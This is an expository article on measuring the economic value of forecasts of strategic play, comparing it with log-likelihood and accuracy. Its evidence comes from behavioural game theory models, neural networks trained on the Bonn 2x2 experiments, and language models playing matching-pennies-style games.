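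With three or more possible moves, as in rock-paper-scissors, a single threshold can no longer describe every decision. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) notes that there is then no simple family of basic scores from which to build the others, because every proper score can be approximated arbitrarily closely by scores that can't be broken down into simpler ones. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, a forecast can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still serve some users badly. For these games, researchers can instead report economic value under several payoff tables, chosen before they see which model wins.

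## What theories of human play were worth in experiments

Camerer, Ho and Chong measured the economic value of theories in two collections of experiments, one of 60 games that people played without feedback and one of seven that they played repeatedly. The theory that fitted the data best was usually also worth following. But in one game, the only model worth following predicted players' choices barely better than a coin flip.

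### Steps of thinking

For the games without feedback, Camerer and colleagues compare Nash equilibrium with their cognitive hierarchy model, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they think. Step-0 players choose at random, step-1 players best-respond to them, and each higher type best-responds to a mixture of the types below it. The share of players who think k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

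$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}$$

The model's only parameter, τ, is the average number of steps that players think ahead. If τ is 1.5, which is close to the median estimate over the 60 games, 22% of players choose at random, 33% think one step ahead, 25% think two and the rest think three or more. Players know the relative sizes of the groups below them, so a step-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at step 0 and 60% at step 1.

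In the game with four rows, a step-1 column player expects random play and chooses Right. Every row player above step 0 chooses Top, the dominant action. Column players at step 2 and above expect enough row players to choose Top that they choose Left instead. The fitted model predicts that 82% of row players choose Top and 45% of column players choose Right, while equilibrium theory predicts 100% and 0%. The actual shares were 92% and 36%.

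### Sixty games without feedback

Three of the five data sets come from other researchers' experiments with payoff tables. Stahl and Wilson had 48 people play 12 games with three actions each, Cooper and Van Huyck had 187 people play eight two-by-two games, and Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta had 36 people play 13 games of various sizes.

Camerer and colleagues ran the other two experiments themselves, with 48 students from Caltech and a nearby community college. The students played 22 games with mixed equilibria and five market entry games. In an entry game, 12 players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of them. Each entrant earns $1 if the market has room for all the entrants, and nothing otherwise. Staying out pays 50 cents.

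For each data set, the researchers estimated τ from the other four. The table compares the resulting economic value with the log-likelihood, which is the negative of log-loss times the number of choices. Log-likelihoods closer to zero are better. The percentages are shares of the available gain.

| Data set | Subjects' payoff | Clairvoyant payoff | Gain from cognitive hierarchy | Gain from Nash equilibrium | Log-likelihood, cognitive hierarchy | Log-likelihood, Nash |
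|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and Wilson | 195 | 243 | 13 (26%) | 5 (10%) | −469 | −1,823 |
| Cooper and Van Huyck | 586 | 664 | 55 (71%) | 30 (39%) | −956 | −5,422 |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | 264 | 306 | 22 (52%) | 15 (35%) | −293 | −1,819 |
| Mixed equilibria | 328 | 708 | 132 (35%) | −17 (−4%) | −884 | −1,270 |
| Market entry | 118 | 176 | 10 (17%) | 2 (3%) | −154 | −154 |

Advice from the cognitive hierarchy model would have raised earnings in every data set, though the range given in the paper's conclusion, 10–50% of the maximum, doesn't match its own table. But in three of Stahl and Wilson's games, many people chose the equilibrium action, which no number of thinking steps leads to. The model's best fit in those games was with τ at zero, which predicts random play.

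Equilibrium theory never scores better than the competing theory on either measure, but how much worse it looks depends on the measure. In the first three data sets, its log-likelihood is very poor, yet players would still have gained by following its advice. In the games with mixed equilibria, its log-likelihood is much closer to the competing theory's, but players would have lost money by following its advice.

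### The cost of an excluded move

Equilibrium theory often predicts a single action for each player, so its log-likelihood would be minus infinity if even one person did something else. To avoid this, Camerer and colleagues gave the excluded actions a probability of 0.0001, which lowers the log-likelihood by 9.2 each time somebody chose one. Equilibrium theory gives no reason to prefer this probability to 0.01, which would have made the reduction 4.6, or to one in a million, which would have made it 13.8.

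The cognitive hierarchy model doesn't need an adjustment, because it assumes that step-0 players choose at random, which gives every action some probability. In a game with four actions and a τ of 1.5, no action gets less than 5.6%. Camerer and colleagues mention this as an advantage of the assumption.

The four-row game shows how much the adjustment matters. Here are several forecasts of the row player's action, scored against the real shares:

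| Forecast of the row player | Log-loss | Advice to the column player | Column player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, with 0.000001 for each excluded action | 1.11 | Left | 65.5 |
| Nash, with 0.0001 | 0.74 | Left | 65.5 |
| Nash, with 0.01 | 0.40 | Left | 65.5 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 0.41 | Left | 65.5 |

With the more generous adjustment, equilibrium theory fits these row players slightly better than the cognitive hierarchy model does. The advice is the same throughout, and would change only once each excluded action had a probability of about 21%.

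Camerer and colleagues chose this game as an example because its ratio of the two theories' likelihoods was the median for its data set. So in a fairly typical game, the better-fitting theory was worth no more to either player, since the column player's best action is the same under both theories and the row player has a dominant action. The cognitive hierarchy's higher economic value in that data set must come from other games.

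A fairer test of fit would allow for mistakes in equilibrium play. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, does this. Players still have correct beliefs about how others play, as in a Nash equilibrium, but they only choose better actions more often, instead of always choosing the best one. If action j has expected payoff U<sub>j</sub>, a player chooses it with probability

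$$P_j = \frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}$$

If λ is zero, play is random. As λ grows, players make fewer mistakes and play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

In their *Behavioural Game Theory* chapter, Camerer and colleagues use the first three data sets to compare QRE with a version of the cognitive hierarchy that also allows for mistakes. QRE's log-likelihoods are 5% to 8% worse (−1,176 against −1,115, for example). In the 2004 table, Nash equilibrium's log-likelihoods were about four to six times as far below zero as the cognitive hierarchy's. The comparisons aren't identical, since in the chapter Camerer and colleagues fit both models to the data they score them on, but most of the gap in the 2004 table seems to come from how Nash equilibrium treats mistakes.

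### When equilibrium advice is a tie

In the market entry games, the two theories have the same log-likelihood, but the cognitive hierarchy model captured 17% of the available gain and equilibrium theory captured 3%. Camerer and colleagues point out that too many people enter when there is little room and too few when there is a lot. Their model predicts this pattern because step-0 players enter half the time, however much room there is. Camerer and colleagues don't explain why two theories that fit equally well differed in economic value.

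A likely reason is that the symmetric equilibrium is exactly at the decision threshold. When the market has room for two, each player enters with a probability of about 15%. The chance that at most one of the 11 others enters is then one half, so entering earns 50 cents on average, the same as staying out.

Suppose people really enter 20% of the time. The chance that there is room for one more falls to 32%, so staying out is better by 18 cents. Forecasting 15% instead of 20% adds only 0.01 to the log-loss, or about half a point of log-likelihood over 48 decisions. A theory can therefore give useful advice by getting the direction of a small departure from equilibrium right, even if it doesn't fit noticeably better.

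Ties probably matter even more in the 22 games with mixed equilibria. One of these games, again the one with the median likelihood ratio for its data set, gives the row player these payoffs. The column player's payoffs are the opposite.

| Row player's action | Column player goes Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Middle | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In equilibrium, the column player chooses Right two thirds of the time and splits the rest evenly. All three of the row player's actions are then worth −0.33, so an equilibrium forecast gives no reason to prefer any of them. Real column players chose Right 83% of the time, Left 13% and Centre 4%. Against those choices, Bottom loses 0.17 on average, Middle 0.57 and Top 0.75. The cognitive hierarchy model forecasts 84% for Right, and the best response to that forecast is Bottom, which was also the best action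 against real players and the one that row players chose least often.

The two forecasts of the column player have log-losses of 0.57 and 0.64. That modest difference is enough to separate the best possible advice from no advice. Equilibrium theory's loss of 17 in these games may also depend on how ties were broken, and the 2004 paper gives no tie-breaking rule for someone following equilibrium advice.

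Equilibrium advice can also be bad even when there is no tie. In the beauty contest, the player whose number is closest to two thirds of the average wins, and the equilibrium advice is to choose zero. First-time players typically average between 20 and 35, so the winning number is usually well above zero. Camerer and colleagues note that people do better choosing for themselves than following this advice.

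### Models of learning

In repeated games, people can learn. The learning models that Camerer and colleagues compare all give each action a score, called its attraction, and update it after every round. They turn attractions into probabilities with the same formula as QRE, using attractions in place of expected payoffs.

In reinforcement learning, people repeat what has worked for them. Only the action they chose becomes more or less attractive, depending on what it earned. In belief learning, people track what others have done, usually giving more weight to recent rounds, and favour actions that would do well if others continued that way. This is equivalent to crediting every action with the payoff it earned or would have earned.

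Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two in a model known as EWA. After round t, the attraction of action j is

$$A_j(t) = \frac{\phi N(t-1)A_j(t-1) + w_j u_j(t)}{N(t)}, \qquad N(t) = \phi(1-\kappa)N(t-1) + 1$$

Here u<sub>j</sub>(t) is what the action earned or would have earned, and N measures the player's accumulated experience. The weight w<sub>j</sub> is 1 for the action the player chose and δ for the others. The parameter φ controls how quickly old experience fades, and κ controls whether attractions behave like averages or running totals. The model is a form of reinforcement learning if δ is zero, and it is belief learning if δ is 1 and κ is zero. Camerer and Ho's estimates of δ on three sets of data were generally around 0.5, so people seemed to give the payoffs they had missed about half the weight of those they received.

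Self-tuning EWA replaces φ, δ and κ with functions of what the player has seen, leaving only λ to estimate. For example, φ stays at 1 while an opponent repeats the same action. If the opponent repeats an action for nine rounds and then switches, φ drops to 0.19 and the model gives earlier rounds much less weight.

### Seven repeated games

Camerer, Ho and Chong tested both versions of EWA, belief learning, a version of reinforcement learning that adjusts for how much payoffs vary, and QRE, which involves no learning. They measured fit by estimating each model on 70% of the subjects in a game and forecasting the other 30%. They measured economic value in each of the seven games by using the model, with parameters from the other six, to advise players. Each cell gives the hit rate, then the change in earnings from following the model's advice.

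| Game | Self-tuning EWA | EWA | Belief learning | Reinforcement learning | QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental divide | 47%, +5.0% | 47%, +5.2% | 25%, +4.6% | 45%, −9.4% | 5%, −30.4% |
| Median action | 74%, +1.5% | 79%, +1.5% | 82%, +1.2% | 74%, +1.3% | 49%, −1.0% |
| Beauty contest | 8%, +49.9% | 6%, +40.8% | 7%, +26.7% | 6%, −7.2% | 4%, −63.5% |
| Price matching | 46%, +10.3% | 43%, +9.8% | 36%, +9.4% | 41%, +3.4% | 27%, +2.7% |
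| Mixed equilibrium | 36%, +7.5% | 36%, +3.0% | 34%, +1.1% | 33%, +5.8% | 35%, −1.8% |
| Patent race | 65%, +1.7% | 65%, +1.2% | 53%, +1.3% | 65%, +2.9% | 40%, +1.2% |
| Pots | 70%, −2.7% | 70%, −1.1% | 66%, −1.3% | 70%, −1.9% | 51%, +9.9% |

Log-likelihood and economic value mostly give similar rankings of the five models. The correlation between the two rankings is between 0.56 and 0.90 in six of the games, though five models are too few for these figures to be precise. In the pots game, the correlation is −0.80.

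Log-likelihood can agree with economic value where the hit rate doesn't. In the price-matching game, two players each name a price between 80 and 200. Both earn the lower price, and the player who named it also gets a bonus at the other's expense. Reinforcement learning has a better hit rate than belief learning here but adds much less economic value. According to Camerer and colleagues, the price it rates most likely is often the right one, but it gives that price too little probability because it learns too slowly. Its log-likelihood is therefore worse, at −561 against −465 for belief learning.

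In the beauty contest, no model predicts the right number more than 8% of the time, which is unsurprising with 101 numbers to choose from. But following self-tuning EWA would have raised earnings by half. Seven players compete for each prize, so a typical player wins about 14% of rounds, and following the model would have raised that to about 21%. Reinforcement learning does badly because most players win nothing in most rounds, which gives the model little to learn from.

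These results changed somewhat between versions of the research. In *Economic Value of EWA Lite*, one of the two EWA models added the most value in every game but one. In the chapter, this was true in every game but two, the patent race and the pots game. Ho and colleagues later accounted for the effect of advice on everyone's later earnings, and still found that most models had value and that self-tuning EWA added the most.

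The reversals in the table may also have a cause unrelated to payoffs. The fit and value figures come from different parameter estimates, so they don't describe exactly the same forecasts. A model whose parameters transfer poorly between games could have a high hit rate and still produce bad advice.

The log-likelihoods of reinforcement learning for the seven games add up to −7,412 when each game has its own parameters, but the total falls to −9,128 when all the games share one set of parameters apart from λ. The total for belief learning falls only from −7,331 to −7,935, and the total for self-tuning EWA stays at about −6,850.

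### The continental divide game

In the continental divide game, groups of seven choose numbers from 1 to 14, and payoffs depend partly on the group's median. In one equilibrium everyone chooses 3 and earns 60 pennies, and in the other everyone chooses 12 and earns 112. Groups tend to move toward the first if their median is 7 or less and toward the second if it is 8 or more. Of the ten groups, the five that started below 7 ended up near 3, and the five that started above 7 ended up near 12.

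The EWA models' gain of about 5% was roughly 80% of the maximum possible gain, and belief learning's gain of 4.6% was about 70% of it. Following reinforcement learning would have cost each player 79 pennies, more than the 55 that perfect foresight could have added.

QRE lost about 254 pennies because its forecast is the same in every round, so it can't suit both groups with a low median and groups with a high one. A player who chooses 12 when the median is 3 loses 100 pennies, and one who chooses 3 when the median is 12 loses 48.

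Reinforcement learning has a far better hit rate than belief learning, 45% against 25%, and a very slightly better log-loss, 1.77 against 1.79. But following reinforcement learning costs players money, while following belief learning brings them most of the available gain.

Camerer and colleagues explain why belief learning fits poorly. At either equilibrium, being one number off costs 2 pennies and being two off costs 8. Belief learning depends only on such differences in payoff, so it forecasts the same spread of choices around 3 as around 12. Players' actual choices clustered more tightly around 12 than around 3. The chapter doesn't connect this error to economic value, but it seems fairly clear that a forecast with the wrong spread can still be valuable if it gets the median right, since the median is what a player needs to know.

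According to the chapter, reinforcement learning gives bad advice because it underestimates how fast people change their strategies. That is probably part of the reason, but the payoff table suggests that a short delay wouldn't be enough to explain it. If the median falls from 5 to 4, someone still responding to 5 will choose 4 and earn 65 pennies, only one less than the maximum. Mistakes about which side of the divide the group is on are much more expensive. The best response to a median of 8 is 10, which earns 89 pennies. If the median is actually 7, choosing 10 earns only 40, while choosing 5 would earn 83.

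Someone following the forecasts of reinforcement learning would have earned 15% less than someone who knew every median. Those forecasts must have been far off in at least some rounds, possibly because the model used parameters from other games.

### The pots game

The pots game, in which players choose which of two markets of different sizes to enter, reverses the rankings almost completely. QRE has the lowest hit rate and the worst log-likelihood, and its log-loss of 0.689 is hardly better than the 0.693 of a coin flip. Reinforcement learning has a log-loss of 0.58 and, like both versions of EWA, correctly predicts 70% of choices. But following QRE would have raised earnings by 9.9%, while following any of the learning models would have lowered them.

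Camerer and colleagues report this result without explaining it. QRE gives the same forecast in every round, so unless the payoffs changed between sessions, following it meant always entering the same market. The gain would then mean that this market was consistently less crowded than it should have been, and that players would have earned about 10% more by entering it every time.

Learning models might predict individuals well and still fail to identify a chance to earn more. If people tend to stay in the same market, a model can get a high hit rate by predicting that they will repeat their last choice. But the best response depends on how many others enter each market, and in an entry game the two markets can pay nearly the same. A small error in the expected number of entrants could then lead the player to choose the less profitable one. The mixed-equilibrium game has a similar pattern,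 with hit rates between 33% and 36% but changes in earnings between −1.8% and 7.5%.

Poorly transferred parameters could also explain the learning models' losses. Calculating fit and economic value from the same forecasts would test this, but the published tables don't include that comparison. The pots result also depends most on the assumption that advice doesn't affect other players, because the chapter's entry games had groups of only three.

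## Neural networks and language models as forecasters of play

Kolumbus and Noti calculated accuracy, log-loss and economic value from the same forecasts, so differently fitted parameters can't explain any disagreement between the measures. The best neural network came first on all three. Further down the ranking, some models with similar scores on one measure differed on another.

### Twelve games in Bonn

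The data come from *Stationary concepts for experimental 2x2-games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008), which tested which equilibrium theory best predicts how often people choose each action. At the University of Bonn, 864 students each played one of 12 two-by-two games for 200 rounds. They played in groups of four row players, who chose Up or Down, and four column players, who chose Left or Right. A computer randomly paired row and column players each round, then showed each player the other's choice.

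Each game has only one equilibrium, in which both players randomise their choices. In six of the games, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. The other six are copies of these with a constant added to some payoffs, which leaves the decision thresholds unchanged but gives the players some room to cooperate.

Selten and Chmura used a fourth measure, the squared distance between predicted and observed frequencies, to rank five theories, Nash equilibrium and four that allow for imperfect play, including QRE. In a comment on *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) corrected some errors in the calculations and found that Nash equilibrium fits worst and the other four fit about equally well. In their reply, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but still thought QRE did worse than two of its rivals.

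### Predicting each game from the other eleven

Kolumbus and Noti dropped the first and last ten rounds, which left 155,520 actions to predict. For each game, they trained a network on the other 11 games and used it to forecast every player's next move. The network's input was both sides' moves over the previous 20 rounds. They did not give it the payoffs, which they used only to calculate the best response to its forecasts.

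Their printed formulas need a small correction because they define the predicted probability as that of action 0. This suits the accuracy formula but makes the log-loss formula penalise correct forecasts. Restating both formulas in terms of the probability of action 1, and rounding each forecast to 0 or 1 before calculating accuracy, gives the usual log-loss and hit rate.

The error must be in the notation of the printed log-loss formula, not in the results. Under that formula, a network with 79.5% accuracy would score at least 0.55, but the paper reports a score of 0.42.

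| Forecaster | Log-loss | Accuracy | Economic value (percentage of hindsight optimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.42 | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| Residual network | 0.423 | 79.3% | 87.4% |
| LSTM network | 0.523 | 74.5% | 82.5% |
| Best fixed distribution | about 0.58 | about 70% | 78.3% |

The convolutional network looks for short patterns of moves anywhere in the sequence. The best fixed distribution forecasts each action's overall frequency in every round, so no other fixed forecast can have a lower log-loss. Its log-loss and accuracy in the table are calculated from the frequencies in an earlier version of the Bonn study, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2005).

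The LSTM did about as well as an inertia rule, which forecasts that everyone will repeat their last move. Much of the improvement over a fixed forecast therefore seems to come from people's tendency to repeat moves. The convolutional network's forecasts must also have drawn on other patterns.

Giving the networks the payoffs helped only when the history was short. With more than 11 rounds of history, networks given only the moves did better on all three measures. Kolumbus and Noti suggest that the moves already contain the information the payoffs would have added, and do not conclude that players ignore payoffs.

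### One game in detail

Xu and Wang (2012), in *Maxent in Experimental 2×2 Population Games*, print the payoffs of all 12 games. These are the payoffs for game 3, with the row player's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 8, 6 | 0, 14 |
| **Down** | 7, 7 | 10, 4 |

Up gives the row player 1 more than Down against Left, but 10 less against Right. The row player should therefore choose Up only if the chance of Left is above 10/11, or 90.9%. By the same reasoning, the column player should choose Right only if the chance of Up is above 3/11, or 27.3%. In the experiment, row players chose Up 16.3% of the time and column players chose Left 79.3% of the time.

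| Forecast | Chance of Up | Chance of Left | Accuracy | Log-loss | Best responses | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | 16.3% | 79.3% | 81.5% | 0.48 | Down, Left | 87% |
| Nash equilibrium | 27.3% | 90.9% | 81.5% | 0.53 | Tie, tie | 72% to 87% |
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | Down, Right | 80% |

In all 12 games, the equilibrium forecast and the observed frequencies both make Down and Left the more likely moves, so they have the same accuracy. Their economic values differ only because of the tie-breaking rule, since equilibrium forecasts leave both players indifferent. If every tie is broken the wrong way, equilibrium theory has a lower economic value than a coin-flip forecast, even though its log-loss is much better.

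A forecast that changes from round to round can do better than any of these. Suppose, as an invented example, that row players tend to repeat themselves, with a 60% chance of Up after Up and a 7.8% chance after Down, which keeps the average at 16.3%. A column player who knows this should choose Right after Up and Left after Down. Accuracy in forecasting row players rises from 84% to 87%, and the column player's earnings rise from 84% of the hindsight optimum to 91%. Only a sixth of rounds follow an Up, but in those rounds the forecast crosses the threshold and the column player has a good chance of earning the payoff of 14.

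### Where the three measures disagreed

The five equilibrium models were all about as accurate as the best fixed distribution. Their economic values ranged from that of a 50–50 forecast, for Nash equilibrium, to that of the best fixed distribution.

The payoffs and observed frequencies give a value of 78.5% for the best fixed distribution over all 12 games, close to the reported 78.3%. The same calculation gives 76% for best-responding to a 50–50 forecast, so the equilibrium models may have been only about two percentage points apart.

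Nash equilibrium's position within that range is weak evidence of how good its forecasts are. Its value over the 12 games could be anywhere from 68% to 78%, depending on how the researchers broke ties, and breaking them by coin flip would give 73%. This spread is slightly wider than the gap between the best fixed distribution and the best network. Down and Right, the second actions, are the best responses to a 50–50 forecast in every game, so a program that always broke ties in favour of the second action would give Nash equilibrium the same value as that forecast.

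Normalised fictitious play, a form of belief learning, had significantly higher economic value than the best fixed distribution, but its log-loss wasn't significantly different. A model can apparently follow changes in play well enough to improve decisions while making other errors that offset the improvement in its log-loss.

Kolumbus and Noti also trained a convolutional network only on other sessions of the game it would forecast. This specialised network had worse log-loss and accuracy than the general one, probably because it had much less data to learn from, but its economic value wasn't significantly lower (p = 0.23). On the six games with the most sessions, its log-loss was 0.448, its accuracy 77.6% and its value 87.4%, close to the general network's 87.5% over all 12 games. Those six games don't seem unusually easy, since the best fixed distribution has a value of about 78% on them,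 as on all 12.

With only 12 games, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two networks are equally valuable. If they are, most of the specialised network's extra errors must have left its forecasts on the correct side of the threshold. Plotting the errors against their distance from the threshold would show whether they did.

The specialised network's accuracy was also statistically indistinguishable from the inertia rule's, yet its economic value was significantly higher. The paper doesn't explain this, but game 3 suggests a reason. After a column player has chosen Left, the inertia rule forecasts Left with certainty, and the best response to that forecast is Up. If the true chance of Left is 85%, choosing Up loses 0.65 points on average. A network that forecasts 85% predicts the same move, so it is equally accurate, but the best response to its forecast is the right one.

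### How much is 87.5% worth?

The percentage of the optimum leaves out what the players earned on their own, but the published figures are enough to estimate those earnings. The players' total earnings are fixed in the six constant-sum games. For the other six, the estimate assumes that the two sides chose independently, which is reasonable because Xu and Wang found that joint play was within about 2% of full randomness by their measure. By this estimate, the players earned about 76% of the hindsight optimum on average.

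| Who or what chooses | Percentage of hindsight optimum |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, with coin flips for ties | 73% |
| The players themselves | 76% |
| Best response to a 50–50 forecast | 76% |
| Best response to the observed frequencies | 78% |
| Best response to the convolutional network | 87.5% |

Following the network would therefore have raised a player's earnings by very roughly 15%. Knowing the exact long-run frequencies would have added only about 3%. People in these games did about as well as someone who assumed the other side was flipping a coin. These figures are averages of percentages, though, and depend on the constants in the payoff tables.

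The subjects couldn't have made these forecasts themselves, because they met a randomly chosen, anonymous opponent in every round and so couldn't track one person's last 20 moves. The network's economic value is what an adviser with access to the opponents' records could have added. Part of that value comes from the records rather than the network's skill.

The test of generalisation is also easier than "previously unseen games" suggests. When the network forecasts game 3, its training data include game 9, which has the same thresholds. Down and Left are the more common moves in all 12 games, so a network could learn this from the labels alone. Shuffling the labels and holding out both games in a pair would make the test harder and could lower all three scores.

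### Language models playing hide-and-seek

With human players, nobody knows the true probability of the next move. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, avoid this problem by having language models play against programs whose move probabilities can be read directly. The game is matching pennies under another name. A seeker wins a point for choosing the same action as the opponent and loses one otherwise, and the scoring is reversed for a hider. Some opponents follow simple patterns, while others estimate what the language model will do next and respond to it. The most sophisticated opponent in the main comparisons, ToM2, models how its own opponent learns.

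The researchers measured forecasts, choices and payoffs separately. They scored forecasts by the mean squared error from the opponent's true probability.

| Change | Forecast error | Choices or payoff | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Qwen2.5-7B on the best replies | 0.168 to 0.131 | Against ToM2, −13.5 to +2.3 points a match as seeker, −14.4 to −1.2 as hider | Forecasts: six recorded ten-round matches. Payoffs: 20 live 50-round matches per role |
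| Training Qwen2.5-7B on the opponent's probabilities | 0.081 to 0.010 when told the opponent's type | No live test | 60 recorded ten-round matches |
| Giving GPT-5.4 the opponent's true belief instead of its own estimate | 0.043 to 0.015 | Agreement with the best reply rose from 66.7% to 96.3% | 54 decisions from six recorded matches |

Training on best replies raised Qwen's score from −13.5, which means winning about 37% of rounds, to +2.3, which means winning about 52%. But the trained model's forecasts were still far worse than a constant guess of 50%, which had an error of 0.052 on the same records. Xie and colleagues point out that payoffs can improve while probabilities remain inaccurate, because payoffs depend only on which side of 50% a forecast falls.

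The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks in the table. The payoffs come from a version of Qwen trained to give only an action, and the forecast errors come from one trained to describe its reasoning as well. The second version also earned more in both roles after training. But the forecast test used only six matches and a different way of questioning the model, so it doesn't show what the model was forecasting while it played.

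Training directly on the opponent's probabilities improved the forecasts, but mainly when the prompt included the opponent's type and settings. Without these details, the error on a fresh set of matches rose from 0.012 to 0.052. Leaving them out of half the training examples reduced the error by about a third, compared with always including them.

In the GPT-5.4 test, the belief is the probability that the opponent assigns to the language model's next action. Knowing it almost reveals the opponent's move, since the opponent is trying to match or avoid that action. With the true belief, GPT-5.4 chose the best reply in 52 of 54 decisions, compared with 36 of 54 with its own estimate. Its expected loss relative to a clairvoyant player fell by 0.19 points a round (95% interval 0.11 to 0.27). This suggests that GPT-5.4's main difficulty was working out what the opponent believed rather than choosing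 a reply. The test used fixed histories, so it didn't measure what GPT-5.4 would have earned in live play.

### A player's payoff and the value of its forecasts

Economic value assumes that someone best-responds to the forecast, but a language model may not best-respond to its own forecast. In one analysis of an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, the action it gave as best was the correct response to its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider but only 394 of 1,000 as seeker. A seeker only has to copy the predicted move, so the other 606 seeker decisions were errors in choosing an action, not in forecasting.

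In one small reinforcement learning experiment, a model's payoff as seeker improved while its forecasts became less valuable. Before training, it predicted the opponent's move correctly 69.7% of the time but lost 13.7 points a match. Copying its own predictions would have won it about 20 points if the opponent's moves had stayed the same. After training, its accuracy fell to 60.3% and copying its predictions would have won about 10 points, but its actual loss shrank to 4.3. There were only six matches per role, and the model's payoff as hider got worse, so the result is an illustration and not evidence of a general pattern.

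The opposite failure also occurred in a longer run that rewarded accurate probabilities. The model's replies were consistent with its own forecasts more than 99% of the time, but the forecasts had an error of 0.117, compared with 0.078 for always forecasting 50%, and the model lost an average of 4.4 points a match.

Xie and colleagues came closest to measuring economic value in a test where a fixed rule outside the model turned its forecast into a move. After the model was trained to predict the opponent's actions, its Brier score improved from 0.348 to 0.228, where a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25. In a live test against more sophisticated opponents, the average payoff also rose, from −9.4 to +0.3 points a match.

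### What other recent models report

Most recent work on predicting human play evaluates predictions by likelihood or accuracy. In *General Social Agents* (2025), language-model agents with prompts based on strategic theory predict how people play a game the first time they play it. On average, the agents gave people's choices a likelihood 1.54 times as high per observation as a baseline without those prompts did, which is a log-loss improvement of 0.43 (ln 1.54). The agents were also the best predictor in more games than any other model. In 86% of games, the agents gave some probability to every choice people made. In the rest, they gave zero probability to at least one choice, which would make the log-loss infinite without some adjustment.

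Wang and colleagues had a language model write and revise programs that predict people's moves in rock-paper-scissors. They measured fit by normalised likelihood, which is one third for the equilibrium forecast. The best program predicted people about as well as a neural network and much better than an extended version of EWA. The paper gives win rates for the people and language models that played, but not the win rate someone would get by acting on the programs' forecasts.

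Anyone with the forecasts could calculate those earnings from the experiment's payoffs, which are 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. They would need to use these exact payoffs because the best response depends on them. If the forecast is rock 45%, scissors 35% and paper 20%, the best response is paper, but it would be rock if a win and a loss counted equally.

Log-likelihood also allows a comparison with human forecasters. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), people watched recorded matches, stopping at several points to predict where the player should move next. They and the researchers' model, the Intuitive Gamer, gave the player's actual move about the same probability. A similar experiment could provide a better baseline for economic value than subjects' earnings, because best-responding to the watchers' forecasts would separate people's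 skill at forecasting from their skill at choosing.

Two models with the same predictive performance may still give different advice. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) tests a neural network for games that people play once. The network is designed so that it can't reason about what other players will do. Alone, it predicts much worse than an earlier network, GameNet. When the researchers add simulated players who best-respond to each network's forecasts, the two models' predictive performance is statistically indistinguishable. A comparison of economic value would show whether their remaining errors lead to different choices.

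In chess, the standard measure of a model is how often it predicts the move a person played. *Chessformer* (2026) uses this measure to test Maia-3, a model trained on online blitz games from players of all levels. Economic value is harder to define, because a single move has no payoff of its own and its worth depends on the rest of the game. Players also see the opponent's move before replying, so a forecast helps only with earlier decisions, such as whether to set a trap that this opponent is likely to fall into.

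## When acting on the forecast changes the other player

The economic values of learning models and neural networks are calculated from recorded play, which assumes that the other players would have made the same moves if someone had followed the advice. This assumption could fail if an opponent responds to the player's new behaviour, which Camerer and colleagues call the boomerang effect, or if so many people take the advice that the whole population starts to play differently. The second problem is a version of the Lucas critique. In the 1970s, the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns estimated under one economic policy can fail to hold under another because people adjust to the change.

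### One round of advice at a time

Researchers base the model's advice for each round on the earlier rounds as the subject actually played them, even if the model had recommended different moves. The result is the average immediate gain from taking the advice once. Someone who followed the advice in every round would create a different history, which could change both the opponent's moves and the model's later forecasts.

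The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how large the error can be. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Defecting is dominant, so it is the best response to any forecast of the opponent's next move.

Suppose a subject cooperates for ten rounds with an opponent who plays tit for tat. The opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the subject's previous move, so the record contains only mutual cooperation.

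| Way of playing | Points against the recorded moves | Points in live play |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in every round, as the subject did | 30 | 30 |
| Defect in every round, as the model recommends | 50 | 14 |
| Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect | 32 | 32 |

Against the opponent's recorded moves, the advice raises the subject's earnings by two thirds and reaches 100% of the hindsight optimum. In live play it would cut those earnings by more than half, because the opponent would defect from the second round on. A better forecast of the next move wouldn't help, since every forecast leads to the same advice. To find the plan in the last row, the player needs to know how the opponent's later moves depend on the player's own moves.

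Camerer and Weigelt's 1988 lending experiment has the same structure, with real subjects. A borrower faces eight lenders in turn, each of whom knows what happened in earlier rounds. Most borrowers earn 150 from defaulting on a loan, 60 from repaying it and 10 if the lender refuses to lend. Borrowers rarely defaulted in the early rounds but usually did in the last two, when lenders had mostly stopped lending.

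A borrower who repays six loans, defaults on the seventh and gets no eighth loan earns 520 in total. Defaulting every time would score 1,060 if the lenders' decisions stayed as recorded, but only 220 if the first default scared off all the later lenders. Camerer and colleagues call the borrower's patience "strategic teaching", which means accepting a poor payoff now to change what others do later.

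### When is the effect small?

Camerer and colleagues acknowledge that their values for learning models don't control for the boomerang effect, but they expect it to be small in most of their games. In the beauty contest and the coordination games, payoffs depend on the average or median choice of a fairly large group. A player in a group of seven who lowers their number by 14 lowers the average by only 2. In most of the other games, the experimenters paired players at random, so an opponent had little chance to respond to one particular person.

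These reasons are good, but they don't cover every case. In the Bonn experiments that Kolumbus and Noti used, each player played the same four opponents in random order for 200 rounds. A player who changed strategy would have altered about a quarter of what each opponent saw.

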